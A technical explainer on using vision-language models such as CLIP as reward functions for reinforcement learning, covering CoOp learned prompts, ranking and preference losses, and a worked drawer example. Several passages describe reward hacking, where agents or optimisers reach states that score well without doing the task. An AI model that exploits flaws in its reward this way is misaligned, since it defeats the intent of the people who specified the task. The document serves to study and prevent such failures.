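# Learned prompts in place of written task descriptions in vision-language rewards

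## How a written description becomes a reward, and where learning can enter

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text together that can measure how well an image fits a sentence. Since about 2022, researchers have used such models to train robots and simulated characters. A person describes the task in writing, the model compares each camera image with that description, and the resulting score becomes the learner's reward. Anyone can specify a task this way, without writing code or collecting examples. But the score depends on the wording, sometimes on a single short word, so some researchers replace all or part of the description with a learned prompt (or soft prompt), a sequence of vectors that is fitted to examples and goes into the model's text side in place of words.

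### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

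return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

In this scheme, only the reward specifies the task. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A robot that has to put a lid on a pot has no score, so somebody must write a program that recognises success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) points out that these programs tend to be fragile, and that some detect whether an object is in place by tracking coloured pixels in one part of the camera image. The usual alternative is to learn the reward from people's judgements, which takes a great many judgements. Mistakes in either kind of reward are serious, because training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well. When the measured reward rises but the agent fails to do the intended task, researchers call this reward hacking.

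### CLIP and cosine similarity

The VLM behind most of the early work is CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021 and presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each outputs a single vector, and the two vectors have the same length, so a program can compare them directly. The comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

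cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP learned from 400 million images with their captions. In each batch, training raised the similarity of every image to its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions.

That is enough to classify pictures without further training. One writes a prompt for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), encodes them all, and turns the similarities between the image and the prompts into probabilities:

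p(class i) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f)/τ)

Here f is the image's vector, wᵢ is the vector of the prompt for class i, and τ is the temperature, a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match.

### From a sentence to a score per frame

A zero-shot reward uses the same mechanism with one prompt and a stream of images. "Zero-shot" means the VLM is unmodified and has received no examples of the task. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) presents the simplest form of this approach. Suppose the task is "a humanoid robot kneeling". The details below of how text is processed follow *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021); sizes differ between versions of CLIP.

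1. The program splits the lower-cased sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of 49,152. It adds a start marker and an end marker. The whole sequence may not exceed 77 tokens.
2. A lookup table turns each number into a word vector, a list of 512 values.
3. The word vectors pass through the text encoder's Transformer, a network that mixes information across positions. The output at the end marker, after a normalisation and a linear projection, is the text embedding: one vector for the whole prompt.
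4. The simulator renders the robot's current state as an image, and the image encoder turns that into an image embedding.
5. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is the reward for that time step.

Steps 1 to 3 happen once, before training begins, because the sentence never changes, while steps 4 and 5 repeat for every frame. During training, the task description is therefore one fixed vector, and the procedure does not require that vector to come from a sentence.

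In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) made an early attempt to use CLIP's raw dot product as a reward. It worked for balancing a double inverted pendulum but not for pushing, stacking or placing blocks. With the prompt "yellow object close to a blue object", the score rose as the objects approached each other but fell in the image where they were closest. They concluded that CLIP could identify the objects but not their spatial relation, and trained a new model on images with automatically generated spatial captions.

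Rocamonde and colleagues did not modify CLIP, and they chose tasks defined by a single body pose. They trained a simulated humanoid for 10 million steps per task, using the first prompt they thought of for each. No programmed measure of success existed for such poses, so one author watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

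| Prompt | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
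| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

The agent learned five of the eight tasks from one sentence each, but success also depended on the simulator's look, the camera position and the model's size. On the kneeling task, the agent succeeded in only 36% of episodes with the simulator's original look. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Model size mattered even more. The robot learned to kneel with the largest public CLIP model, but its success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller ones tested. In the companion article *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) add that they saw behaviour resembling reward hacking in preliminary runs with smaller models, and none with bigger ones.

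Rewording the descriptions did not fix the three weak tasks. The authors suspect that the humanoid's round feet make standing on one leg nearly impossible. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, so CLIP may not detect the difference.

### A correction written by hand

An image embedding carries a good deal that has nothing to do with kneeling, such as the floor, the lighting and the robot's colour. Rocamonde and colleagues propose to filter some of this out with a second sentence, which describes the scene in its neutral state: "a humanoid robot". They call the method goal-baseline regularization. Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the current image, each scaled to length 1. Draw the straight line through b and g, and let P(s) be the point on it nearest to s. The reward is then

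R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖αP(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine similarity, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 the reward depends only on how far the image has moved along the line from "a humanoid robot" towards "a humanoid robot kneeling". The authors prefer values in between because the line may miss something relevant.

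In MountainCar, a standard test where a car must climb a hill, the correction made the reward rise smoothly towards the summit, provided the scene had realistic textures. On the kneeling task, it brought scores closer to human labels, especially with small CLIP models. On the three weak humanoid tasks, a mild correction changed little and a strong one made results worse. The success rates in the table come from runs without the correction. The method needs no training data, but choosing α well requires some checking against labelled images or trained agents.

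### How much the wording matters

The best-known measurement comes from image classification. Zhou and colleagues found that putting "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy by more than 5% on Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects. The added word wouldn't change what a person understands. Adding hints about the subject, such as "texture" for images of surface textures or "satellite" for aerial images, also helped.

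Results from classification may not carry over to rewards, because classification depends only on which prompt fits best, whereas an agent trains on the scores themselves for millions of steps. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) tested how wording affects the behaviour of trained agents. Their agents learned to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The reward was 1 when CLIP's probability for the goal description, computed against descriptions of other tasks, exceeded a threshold. They trained agents with four templates: "Open [TASK]", "Open the [TASK] app", "Screenshot of [TASK]" and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android". The more descriptive and specific templates did better when measured by the true return, which the agents never saw. Their explanation is that captions on the web describe what a picture shows and are seldom commands,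 so a description of the finished state works better with CLIP than a command.

Gumbsch and colleagues found the same effect in a newer kind of VLM, one that watches a video and answers whether the task is complete. With the standard instruction for placing a can, the model reported success in 26.1% of the clips in which the task was not yet done. A reward given for an unfinished task is called a false positive reward. Changing only the instruction reduced the false positive rate to zero, but the share of real successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same three demonstrations used to choose the wording, so they somewhat overstate the new instruction's benefit, but agents trained with it did solve the task more often.

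The wording of a prompt matters more when the VLM reward has to define the task than when it only gives the agent varied practice before training on the actual task. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the reward only for such practice and compared six styles of prompt, from "Pick up the [NOUN]" to snippets of Shakespeare. Without an added bonus for exploration, the Shakespeare prompts worked about as well as the best task-related style.

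The same models can also miss changes of wording that reverse the task. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction, then negated the instruction, swapped the order of two steps, or removed a step. The cosine similarity stayed high. Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023), in *FoMo rewards*, trace this to CLIP's training, which tends to produce a "bag of words" representation that places "do A then B" very close to "do B then A". These errors inflate rewards. When Huang and colleagues compared an artificial reward with false positives to one that missed successes, the false positives reduced the agent's final score more.

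*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested which words in an instruction affect the reward. It used Robometer, a VLM trained specifically to reward robots, to rescore 3,584 recorded attempts at opening a drawer, changing only the instruction. Attempts that opened the middle drawer, as intended, averaged 0.68 under "open the middle drawer", 0.01 under "pick up the cup", and 0.75 under "open the top drawer", even though all of them fail at that last task. Robometer therefore responds to the kind of task but hardly to which drawer the instruction names. A robot policy trained on this reward opened the correct drawer 10 percentage points more often and opened only the wrong one 11 points more often.

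General-purpose models make related mistakes. *D&A* (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to score a robot video against "unfold the shirt", the opposite of the robot's real instruction. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, so it rewarded any motion. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gives full marks to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and two out of five to a successful one. These are single examples, and better prompting might fix either of them, but they make it hard to argue that scale alone has solved the problem.

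### Four places for data

How much could a better text vector help? Rocamonde and colleagues derive an expression that gives part of the answer. Take a set of frames, some showing the task done and some not, and let m₊ and m₋ be the average image embeddings of the two groups. The correlation between CLIP's score and the truth is then

ρ = (σ_done / σ_score) · g · (m₊ − m₋)

where the σ's are the standard deviations of the done/not-done labels and of the scores. A good text embedding g therefore points along the difference between the two averages, without also picking up variation that has nothing to do with the task. Choosing words is a roundabout way of aiming that vector. With labelled frames one can aim it directly.

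If the image encoder gives nearly the same embedding to a robot with crossed arms and a robot standing normally, m₊ − m₋ is close to zero, and changes on the text side will have little effect. The averages also describe only the labelled frames, while an agent in training keeps reaching new ones.

Training data can shape the word vectors of step 2, before they reach the text encoder. Zhou and colleagues' CoOp method learns the vectors around a class name and leaves all of CLIP unchanged. It needs labelled images, from 1 to 16 per class in their experiments. For a reward, the equivalent is frames labelled with the task they show or how far it has progressed. Learning the vectors also requires access to the model's weights, because the error signal has to travel back through the text encoder.

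Another option is to leave the input unchanged and adjust the text embedding, either by fitting the vector directly or by adding a projection head, a small trained network after the frozen encoder. For a single task, frames labeled as done or not done are enough training data. A head that must handle new instructions needs videos of many different tasks, each paired with its description, to learn a correction that holds across tasks.

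Extra prompts can represent failure, so that the reward depends on whether an image or video looks more like success than failure. In handwritten versions, Baumli and colleagues compare the goal with descriptions of other tasks, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues give a reward only if the goal text scores higher than a set of negative texts. *Adapt2Reward* (2024) instead learns these prompts, one for each cluster of similar failures. Learning them requires videos of failed attempts, which somebody has to let a robot produce.

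Finally, a language model or VLM can propose new wordings, with labelled examples used to choose which one to keep. *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models* (2023) does this for CLIP with a few labelled images per class and arrives at templates such as "An image of a {} with bright and natural lighting". The search needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. For their robot rewards, Gumbsch and colleagues used three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot, labelling at every time step whether the task was complete. Each demonstration supplies many negative examples, because every clip that stops before the end shows an unfinished task. But successful demonstrations don't include mistakes such as opening the wrong drawer.

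## CoOp: learning the words around a class name

Context Optimization (CoOp) is the usual starting point for learned prompts in vision-language models. Zhou and colleagues published it in 2021 to replace prompt engineering, the search for good wording by trial and error. Prompt engineering already requires labelled images to test which wording classifies best. CoOp uses such images to compute the prompt directly.

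### The prompt

A written prompt such as "a photo of a dog" enters the text encoder's Transformer as a row of word vectors. CoOp keeps the vectors of the class name and puts free vectors in the other places:

t = [V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]_M [CLASS]

Each [V] is a context vector of 512 numbers, the same size as a CLIP word vector. The experimenter chooses M, the number of context vectors, in advance. Context vectors aren't looked up in the vocabulary, so they can take any values, and the trained ones mostly don't correspond to any readable phrase. The encoder processes the row like any other sentence, and its output at the end marker is the text embedding of the class. Replacing "dog" with "cat" in the last place gives the embedding for cats with the same context.

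Training adjusts 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers when M = 4, and 8,192 when M = 16, the setting in most of the experiments. All of CLIP's weights stay frozen.

The class name can also go in the middle, with half of the context vectors on each side. The later vectors can add a description after the name or end the sentence early, as a full stop would. Both positions gave nearly the same accuracy. The starting values also made little difference. Over 11 datasets, four vectors that started from small random numbers and four that started from the word vectors of "a photo of a" both averaged 72.65% accuracy.

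### The loss and its path through the text encoder

Training requires images with class labels. For each image, the image encoder computes the embedding f, and the text encoder g computes one embedding per class from the prompts t₁ to t_K. The zero-shot classification formula then gives the probability pᵢ of class i, with g(tᵢ) replacing the written prompt's vector wᵢ and τ again denoting the temperature.

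The loss is cross-entropy, which Du, Niu and Zhao (2024), in *Mixture of Prompt Learning for Vision Language Models*, write out for CoOp as a sum over the training images. If yₙ is the correct class of image n, then

L = − Σₙ log p(class yₙ for image n)

An image adds almost nothing to the loss when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and adds more as that probability falls.

To reduce the loss, the training program computes how it would respond to a small change in each context vector V. For a single image with correct class y, the chain rule gives

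∂L/∂V = (1/τ) Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1[i = y]) · ∂cos(g(tᵢ), f)/∂V

where 1[i = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three classes, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The brackets come to 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the second prompt strongly towards the image, pushes the first away almost as strongly and pushes the third away a little. When the classes share a context, all three forces act on the same vectors, and the update is a compromise between them.

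The last factor in the formula describes how the cosine depends on the context vectors. To compute it, the program works backwards from the cosine through every layer of the text encoder, a Transformer, to the context vectors at its input. This calculation uses the encoder's weights but doesn't change them. A context vector can therefore affect a class's embedding only in ways the pretrained encoder allows, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this lets CoOp draw on the knowledge stored in those weights.

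If all the cosines for an image rose by the same amount, the probabilities would stay the same, and so would CoOp's loss. Training therefore determines how the classes compare but not the absolute level of their scores. An agent whose reward is the plain cosine with one task description depends on that level, because it compares scores across frames. A reward computed as a probability against other task descriptions avoids this problem, but it needs a sensible set of alternatives.

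Each training step runs the text encoder forwards and backwards for every class in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the context by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient. They made up to 200 passes over the training images and kept that multiple tiny during the first pass because early gradients sometimes exploded. After training, the context is fixed, so a program can compute the text embeddings once and store them, and using a learned prompt then takes no more computation than using a written one.

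### How many vectors, and whether classes should share them

In the original experiments, average accuracy over the 11 datasets rose as the context grew from 4 to 8 to 16 vectors, although shorter contexts generalized better when the style of the images changed. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of length on seven of these datasets, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 Transformer as the image encoder. With 16 training images per class, accuracy was 80.56% for 16 vectors and 80.01% for 4. With one image per class, both lengths reached about 68%.

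They also tested whether the 16 vectors need to be independent by making each one a weighted sum of the same four learned vectors. This raised accuracy by almost two points with one image per class and lowered it by half a point with 16 images. Fixing the weights at random and training only the four vectors worked about as well. Even a single learned vector, repeated 16 times with random weights, reached 77.88% with 16 images per class. Sixteen independent vectors contain 8,192 numbers, which is evidently too many to learn usefully from a few labelled images.

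Giving each class its own vectors greatly increases the total number of vectors. Zhou and colleagues call this class-specific context, as opposed to the unified context that all classes share. With M = 16 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, class-specific context contains about 8.2 million numbers.

Shared context did better on average. It was clearly ahead on everyday objects, scenes and human actions, and also on pets and food. Class-specific context was better for car models, flower species, aircraft types, textures and satellite images, especially with 16 images per class. With fewer than eight images per class it mostly did worse, as expected given that it has many more parameters to fit. The need for fine distinctions doesn't explain the pattern, because telling apart pet breeds or dishes requires them too. But those were also the two datasets on which CoOp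 showed signs of overfitting, which extra parameters can make worse.

Sharing the context is also useful for rewards because a shared context can be placed before a task name that did not appear in training. With class-specific context, each new task would need its own examples to learn its vectors.

### The experiment on eleven datasets

Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class, tested it on the full test sets and averaged three runs. In the main experiment, they used a ResNet-50 image encoder, one of the smaller ones that OpenAI released with CLIP. They compared CoOp with two baselines. The first was zero-shot CLIP with a prompt written for each dataset, such as "a photo of a [CLASS], a type of pet." or "a centered satellite photo of [CLASS]." These prompts already contained helpful hints, so the baseline was fair. The second was a linear probe, a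 new classifier with one vector of weights per class, trained from scratch on CLIP's image features without any text.

*A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation* (2024) lists the accuracies, in percent, for 16 images per class. The last column is CoOp's gain over the written prompt, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Images of | Written prompt | Linear probe | CoOp | Gain |
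| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroSAT | land from satellites | 37.56 | 82.76 | 83.53 | +45.97 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 66.14 | 94.95 | 94.51 | +28.37 |
| DTD | surface textures | 42.32 | 63.97 | 63.58 | +21.26 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 55.61 | 70.08 | 73.36 | +17.75 |
| UCF101 | human actions | 61.46 | 73.72 | 75.71 | +14.25 |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft types | 17.28 | 36.39 | 31.26 | +13.98 |
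| SUN397 | scenes | 58.52 | 67.15 | 69.26 | +10.74 |
| Caltech101 | everyday objects | 86.29 | 90.63 | 91.83 | +5.54 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 mixed classes | 58.18 | 55.87 | 62.95 | +4.77 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 85.77 | 76.42 | 87.01 | +1.24 |
| Food101 | dishes | 77.31 | 70.17 | 74.67 | −2.64 |
| Average | | 58.77 | 71.10 | 73.42 | +14.65 |

A few specialised datasets account for much of the average gain of about 15 points. EuroSAT has only ten classes, so 160 labelled images were enough to more than double the accuracy. On ImageNet, 16,000 labelled images raised accuracy by less than five points. Where the written prompt already scored above 75%, CoOp improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it.

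On OxfordPets and Food101, adding training images stopped helping, which Zhou and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. They suggest stronger regularisation, such as a penalty on large values in the context vectors. They also attribute the Food101 result to wrong labels on some of the training images. The linear probe did even worse on Food101, so the problem wasn't specific to prompts.

UCF101 is the dataset closest to a robot's task, because its classes are actions. Its images are single frames from the middle of each video, and the written prompt was "a photo of a person doing [CLASS]." A gain of 14 points shows that a learned context can help CLIP tell actions apart. But CLIP only had to name an action in progress, not judge whether it had succeeded, which a reward requires.

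Part of the improvement was available without any training. OpenAI had suggested prompt ensembling, which combines classifiers built from several written templates, such as "a bad photo of the [CLASS]." Ensembling raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.18% to 60.41%, nearly half of CoOp's gain, though OpenAI had tuned the templates extensively on ImageNet.

These results are from 2021 with a small model, and simpler methods have since done better. *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline* describes a classifier that needs no gradient training. It averages the image embeddings of each class, estimates how the embeddings spread around those averages, and computes the weights of a linear classifier from a formula. When this classifier was added to CLIP's zero-shot scores, the combination averaged 76.05% on the same 11 datasets, against CoOp's 73.42%. However, the method used extra labelled images to choose how much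 weight to give the new classifier.

### Which part of the model to tune

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the same images would help more if used elsewhere in the model. They compared CoOp with several alternatives on ImageNet, again with a ResNet-50 and 16 images per class.

| What training changes | Accuracy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (written prompt) | 58.18% | – |
| CLIP's image encoder | 18.28% | −39.90 |
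| A new classifier on the image features (linear probe) | 55.87% | −2.31 |
| A transformation layer after the text encoder | 58.86% | +0.68 |
| A bias added to the text encoder's output | 60.93% | +2.75 |
| Context vectors before the text encoder (CoOp) | 62.95% | +4.77 |

The methods in the last three rows all adjust the text side, and the one that does so before the encoder helped most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that gradients passing through the text encoder carry more useful information. This is plausible because the context interacts with each class name inside the Transformer, so the same 16 vectors can move the embeddings of "goldfish" and "toilet paper" in different directions. Still, the bias achieved more than half of CoOp's gain without sending any gradient through the encoder.

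The implications for a reward with a single task are less clear. Such a reward uses only one text embedding, and fitting that embedding directly can produce any vector that a prompt could. Training a prompt through the encoder could then help only by guiding the search or ruling out bad solutions, and a comparison over 1,000 classes doesn't test whether it does either.

The same reasoning applies to the linear probe, which can represent any set of class vectors that CoOp can find. Its weakness was that it started from scratch, without using what CLIP had learned about the class names, and this hurts most when training images are scarce. *Proto-CLIP* (2023) reports that the probe's ImageNet accuracy is 22.07% with one image per class and 41.29% with four, far below the written prompt. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) therefore starts the probe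 from the text embeddings of the class names. Even this version reached its best test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training images, and the best stopping point differed between datasets, so finding it takes additional labelled images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* that the test procedure inherited from CoOp includes extra validation images, which a user with only a few examples would not have. They tested CLAP and LP++, two improved linear probes that don't use these images. Both beat a popular kind of classifier that mixes each class's text embedding with its average image embedding, even when the mixing ratio was chosen using the test set. The comparison did not include CoOp, but it shows that the weak 2021 probe is a poor measure of what a linear classifier can do.

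*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) notes that a linear probe works only for the classes it was trained on. CoOp with a shared context accepts any class name, although it often does worse than a written prompt on classes absent from training.

The 18.28% figure for the image encoder helped persuade many researchers that full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, cannot work with so few images. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, trace such failures mainly to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. They trained both encoders of a ViT-B/16 model on 16 ImageNet images per class. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 39.7% with the popular optimiser Adam but rose to 73.9% with plain SGD. CoOp reached 71.92% with the same kind of model and the same number of images. Averaged over the 11 datasets,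 full fine-tuning with SGD also beat CoOp at every number of images per class.

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. With only a few images, this estimate is too small, so the updates are too large. In tests on three datasets with one image per class, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's. When Mrabah and colleagues scaled Adam down to match SGD's first step, its average accuracy on six datasets rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. Their experiments show that tuning the whole model on a handful of images can work, but they don't establish what went wrong in the 2021 experiment, which differed in tuning only the image encoder of a ResNet-50.

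CoOp is slow to train despite having few parameters. On SUN397 with 16 images per class, Mrabah and colleagues needed 1 hour and 18 minutes to train CoOp, 20 minutes for full fine-tuning and 2 minutes for the linear probe LP++. They attribute CoOp's time mainly to its long training schedule. CoOp does save storage, because a learned prompt is a few thousand numbers per dataset, while full fine-tuning produces a new copy of a model with more than 120 million weights. But full fine-tuning can change the image encoder, which might help with poses that CLIP hardly tells apart, such as crossed arms and ordinary standing.

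## Training the text side to score task progress

A prompt trained with CoOp helps CLIP choose among classes. When the same kind of prompt is used as a reward, it has to score successive frames of a single task, and having only one task makes the mathematics much simpler.

### One task, one vector

Suppose the task is to open a drawer and CLIP stays frozen. A learned prompt, like a written one, then gives the reward a single fixed text embedding. Let w be this embedding and f the embedding of the current image, both scaled to length 1. The reward is their cosine similarity:

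r = w · f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d

Here d is the number of coordinates, 512 in some CLIP models. The reward is linear in the normalized image embedding, so each coordinate of f has a fixed weight. A linear reward adds up evidence and can't require two conditions at once. If the reward increases when the drawer is open and when the gripper has released the handle, strong evidence of the open drawer can make up for a gripper that is still holding on.

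The prompt's context vectors, however many there are, affect the reward only through the prompt's embedding, w. An image gets the highest possible score, 1, when its embedding equals w. Training a prompt for one task therefore means choosing the point in the embedding space that should score highest.

A second prompt can describe failure. If w₊ and w₋ are the embeddings of the success and failure prompts, CLIP's usual formula gives

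p(success) = exp(w₊ · f/τ) / (exp(w₊ · f/τ) + exp(w₋ · f/τ))

and the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), simplify to

log-odds = (w₊ − w₋) · f / τ

This is again linear in f. It has the form of logistic regression with three restrictions: there is no constant term, w₊ − w₋ has length at most 2, and the text encoder must be able to produce both w₊ and w₋.

Some rewards already pair a positive written prompt with a negative one. One variant in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* subtracts the embedding of the opposite instruction, such as "close microwave", from that of the real one. It then takes the dot product of this difference and the change in the image embedding since the first frame. *CURVE* (2025) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to improve photographs. Its positive prompt is "a good photo of" followed by an object's name, and its negative prompt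 is "a bad, saturated, blacked out photo of nothing". The reward is the improvement from one step to the next in how well the photo fits the positive prompt rather than the negative one.

With several tasks and a shared context, the text encoder has more to contribute. Let V be the context vectors and w_k the embedding for task k. A small change ΔV in the context moves every task's embedding at once:

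Δw_k ≈ J_k ΔV

where J_k is the matrix of derivatives of w_k with respect to V. Training on drawers therefore also moves the vectors for doors and windows. That helps if all the tasks need the same correction, for example because every image comes from the same simulator. It does harm if the correction suits only drawers. Vectors fitted separately for each task avoid this interference.

### Three losses

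The most direct way to train a pair of prompts is with frames labelled as success (y = 1) or failure (y = 0), using CoOp's cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The labels mark both a half-open drawer and an untouched one as failures. If the reward still rises as the drawer opens, it is because the image encoder happens to place half-open drawers between closed and fully open ones.

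A ranking loss trains progress directly. It takes two frames from a video of a successful attempt and penalises the reward unless the later frame scores higher by at least a margin δ:

L = max(0, r(earlier) − r(later) + δ)

For a linear reward, r(later) − r(earlier) equals w · (f_later − f_earlier), so training depends only on how the image embedding changes over time. Nobody has to label individual frames. But the loss also rewards anything else that changes steadily during the video, such as a shadow or the position of the arm, and it treats every later frame as better, even though demonstrations don't always progress smoothly. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trains a CLIP-like model on videos of people in kitchens to score progress towards a goal. In one robot video, the model's score dipped when the robot lifted a hat higher than the task required. Ranking that clip's frames by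 time would train the model to ignore the detour.

Pairwise preferences don't rely on time. Someone compares two images, A and B, and says which is closer to the goal. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two rewards into a probability,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice. With a linear reward, this is logistic regression on the difference f_A − f_B. Cosine similarities need a scale factor here, because even a gap of 0.48 between two images gives a preference probability of only 62%.

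Another model can supply the comparisons. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a large VLM such as GPT-4V a written goal and two images from the agent's attempts. The VLM writes an analysis of both images, then chooses one. The program discards pairs that the VLM can't decide between. These labels train a separate reward network, not a prompt, but the same loss would work for a prompt. Because the images come from the agent, the training data include new states as the agent reaches them.

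However, a reward learned from wrong comparisons can give the agent the wrong incentives. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) added RL-VLM-F's reward to a sparse reward, which the agent receives only on success. The added reward sped up learning to open a window or a microwave, but it hindered learning a good policy for pressing a button, turning on a stove burner or flipping a light switch. The paper attributes this harm to labelling errors.

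Ranking and preference losses constrain only differences between scores, so adding the same number to every reward leaves these losses unchanged. In episodes of fixed length, this shift doesn't affect which policy is best. It can if episodes end on success, because an agent that receives a positive reward at every step may collect more by hovering near the goal than by finishing. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding the change in score from one frame to the next, so a constant cancels out and staying in a high-scoring state adds no reward.

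### An invented drawer

Training can correct one error and introduce another. As a small example, suppose an image encoder has only three outputs: how clearly the drawer is visible, how open it looks, and how near the gripper is to the handle. A successful frame has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) because the drawer is open and the gripper has moved away. In a near miss, the gripper is at the handle but the drawer is closed, which gives (0.8, 0, 0.6).

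Photographs captioned "opening a drawer" often show a hand at the handle. So suppose the written prompt has the embedding (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), with more weight on the gripper than on the opening. The near miss then scores higher than the success, as the first column of scores in the table shows.

| Frame | Written prompt (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | Learned vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Success frame as vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
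| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.856 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Near miss (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.928 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Closed, but looks open (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.768 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With a margin of 0.1, the ranking loss for the written prompt is 0.928 − 0.856 + 0.1 = 0.172. Training moves the vector in the direction of success minus near miss, which is (0, 0.6, −0.6), so the weight on the opening rises and the weight on the gripper falls. If training ends at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the vector scores the success at 0.96 and the near miss at 0.48, so the loss is zero.

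Now suppose the robot knocks a dark tray against the front of the closed drawer, and the encoder mistakes the tray for an opening. The embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which the learned vector scores at 1.0, higher than a real success. The written prompt would have scored it below success. No such frame appeared in training, so the loss did not reflect this error. Training a policy to maximize the reward pushes it toward such states, which is how an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking.

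Using the success frame's embedding as the vector would be safer, because no other embedding could then score higher than the success. But the closed drawer with the tray would still come close, at 0.96, and the gap between success and near miss would shrink from 0.48 to 0.36. The vector that separates the two frames best, roughly (0, 0.71, −0.71), widens the gap to 0.85, but the success then scores only 0.42, so many other images could score higher. A loss that keeps widening the gap can therefore pull the vector away from real successes. In practice, successful frames also differ from one another, so one vector can't match them all exactly.

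Another option is to remove the misleading information from the images. *CoRe* (2026) makes the robot arm transparent in the simulated images used to train its reward model, and points the camera at the objects. This would delete the third coordinate in the example, but a real camera cannot make the arm transparent.

### Learned prompts as targets

No published experiment appears to have trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the score of a CoOp-style prompt, in which context vectors are learned around a task name while CLIP stays frozen. The closest work in robotics is Adapt2Reward, which learns failure prompts. The closest test of whether such prompts still score reliably when optimised against comes from photo editing.

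Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Backlit Image Enhancement*, trained a network to correct photographs taken against the light. They first learned two prompts of 16 vectors each, one from 384 well-lit photos and one from 380 backlit photos. They used the cross-entropy loss given above for success and failure, and the prompts contained no class name. They then trained the editing network to make its output match the well-lit prompt better than the backlit one, with a penalty for changing the photo's content.

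The researchers then used the network's own outputs to train the prompts. A ranking loss required real well-lit photos to score better than the edited ones, and the edited ones to score better than the originals. The researchers alternated between updating the prompts and updating the network. Midway through, some regions of the edited photos had over-saturated colours, which further rounds corrected. The over-saturated photos were similar to the closed drawer that looked open, in that they scored better with the prompts than a viewer would have rated them.

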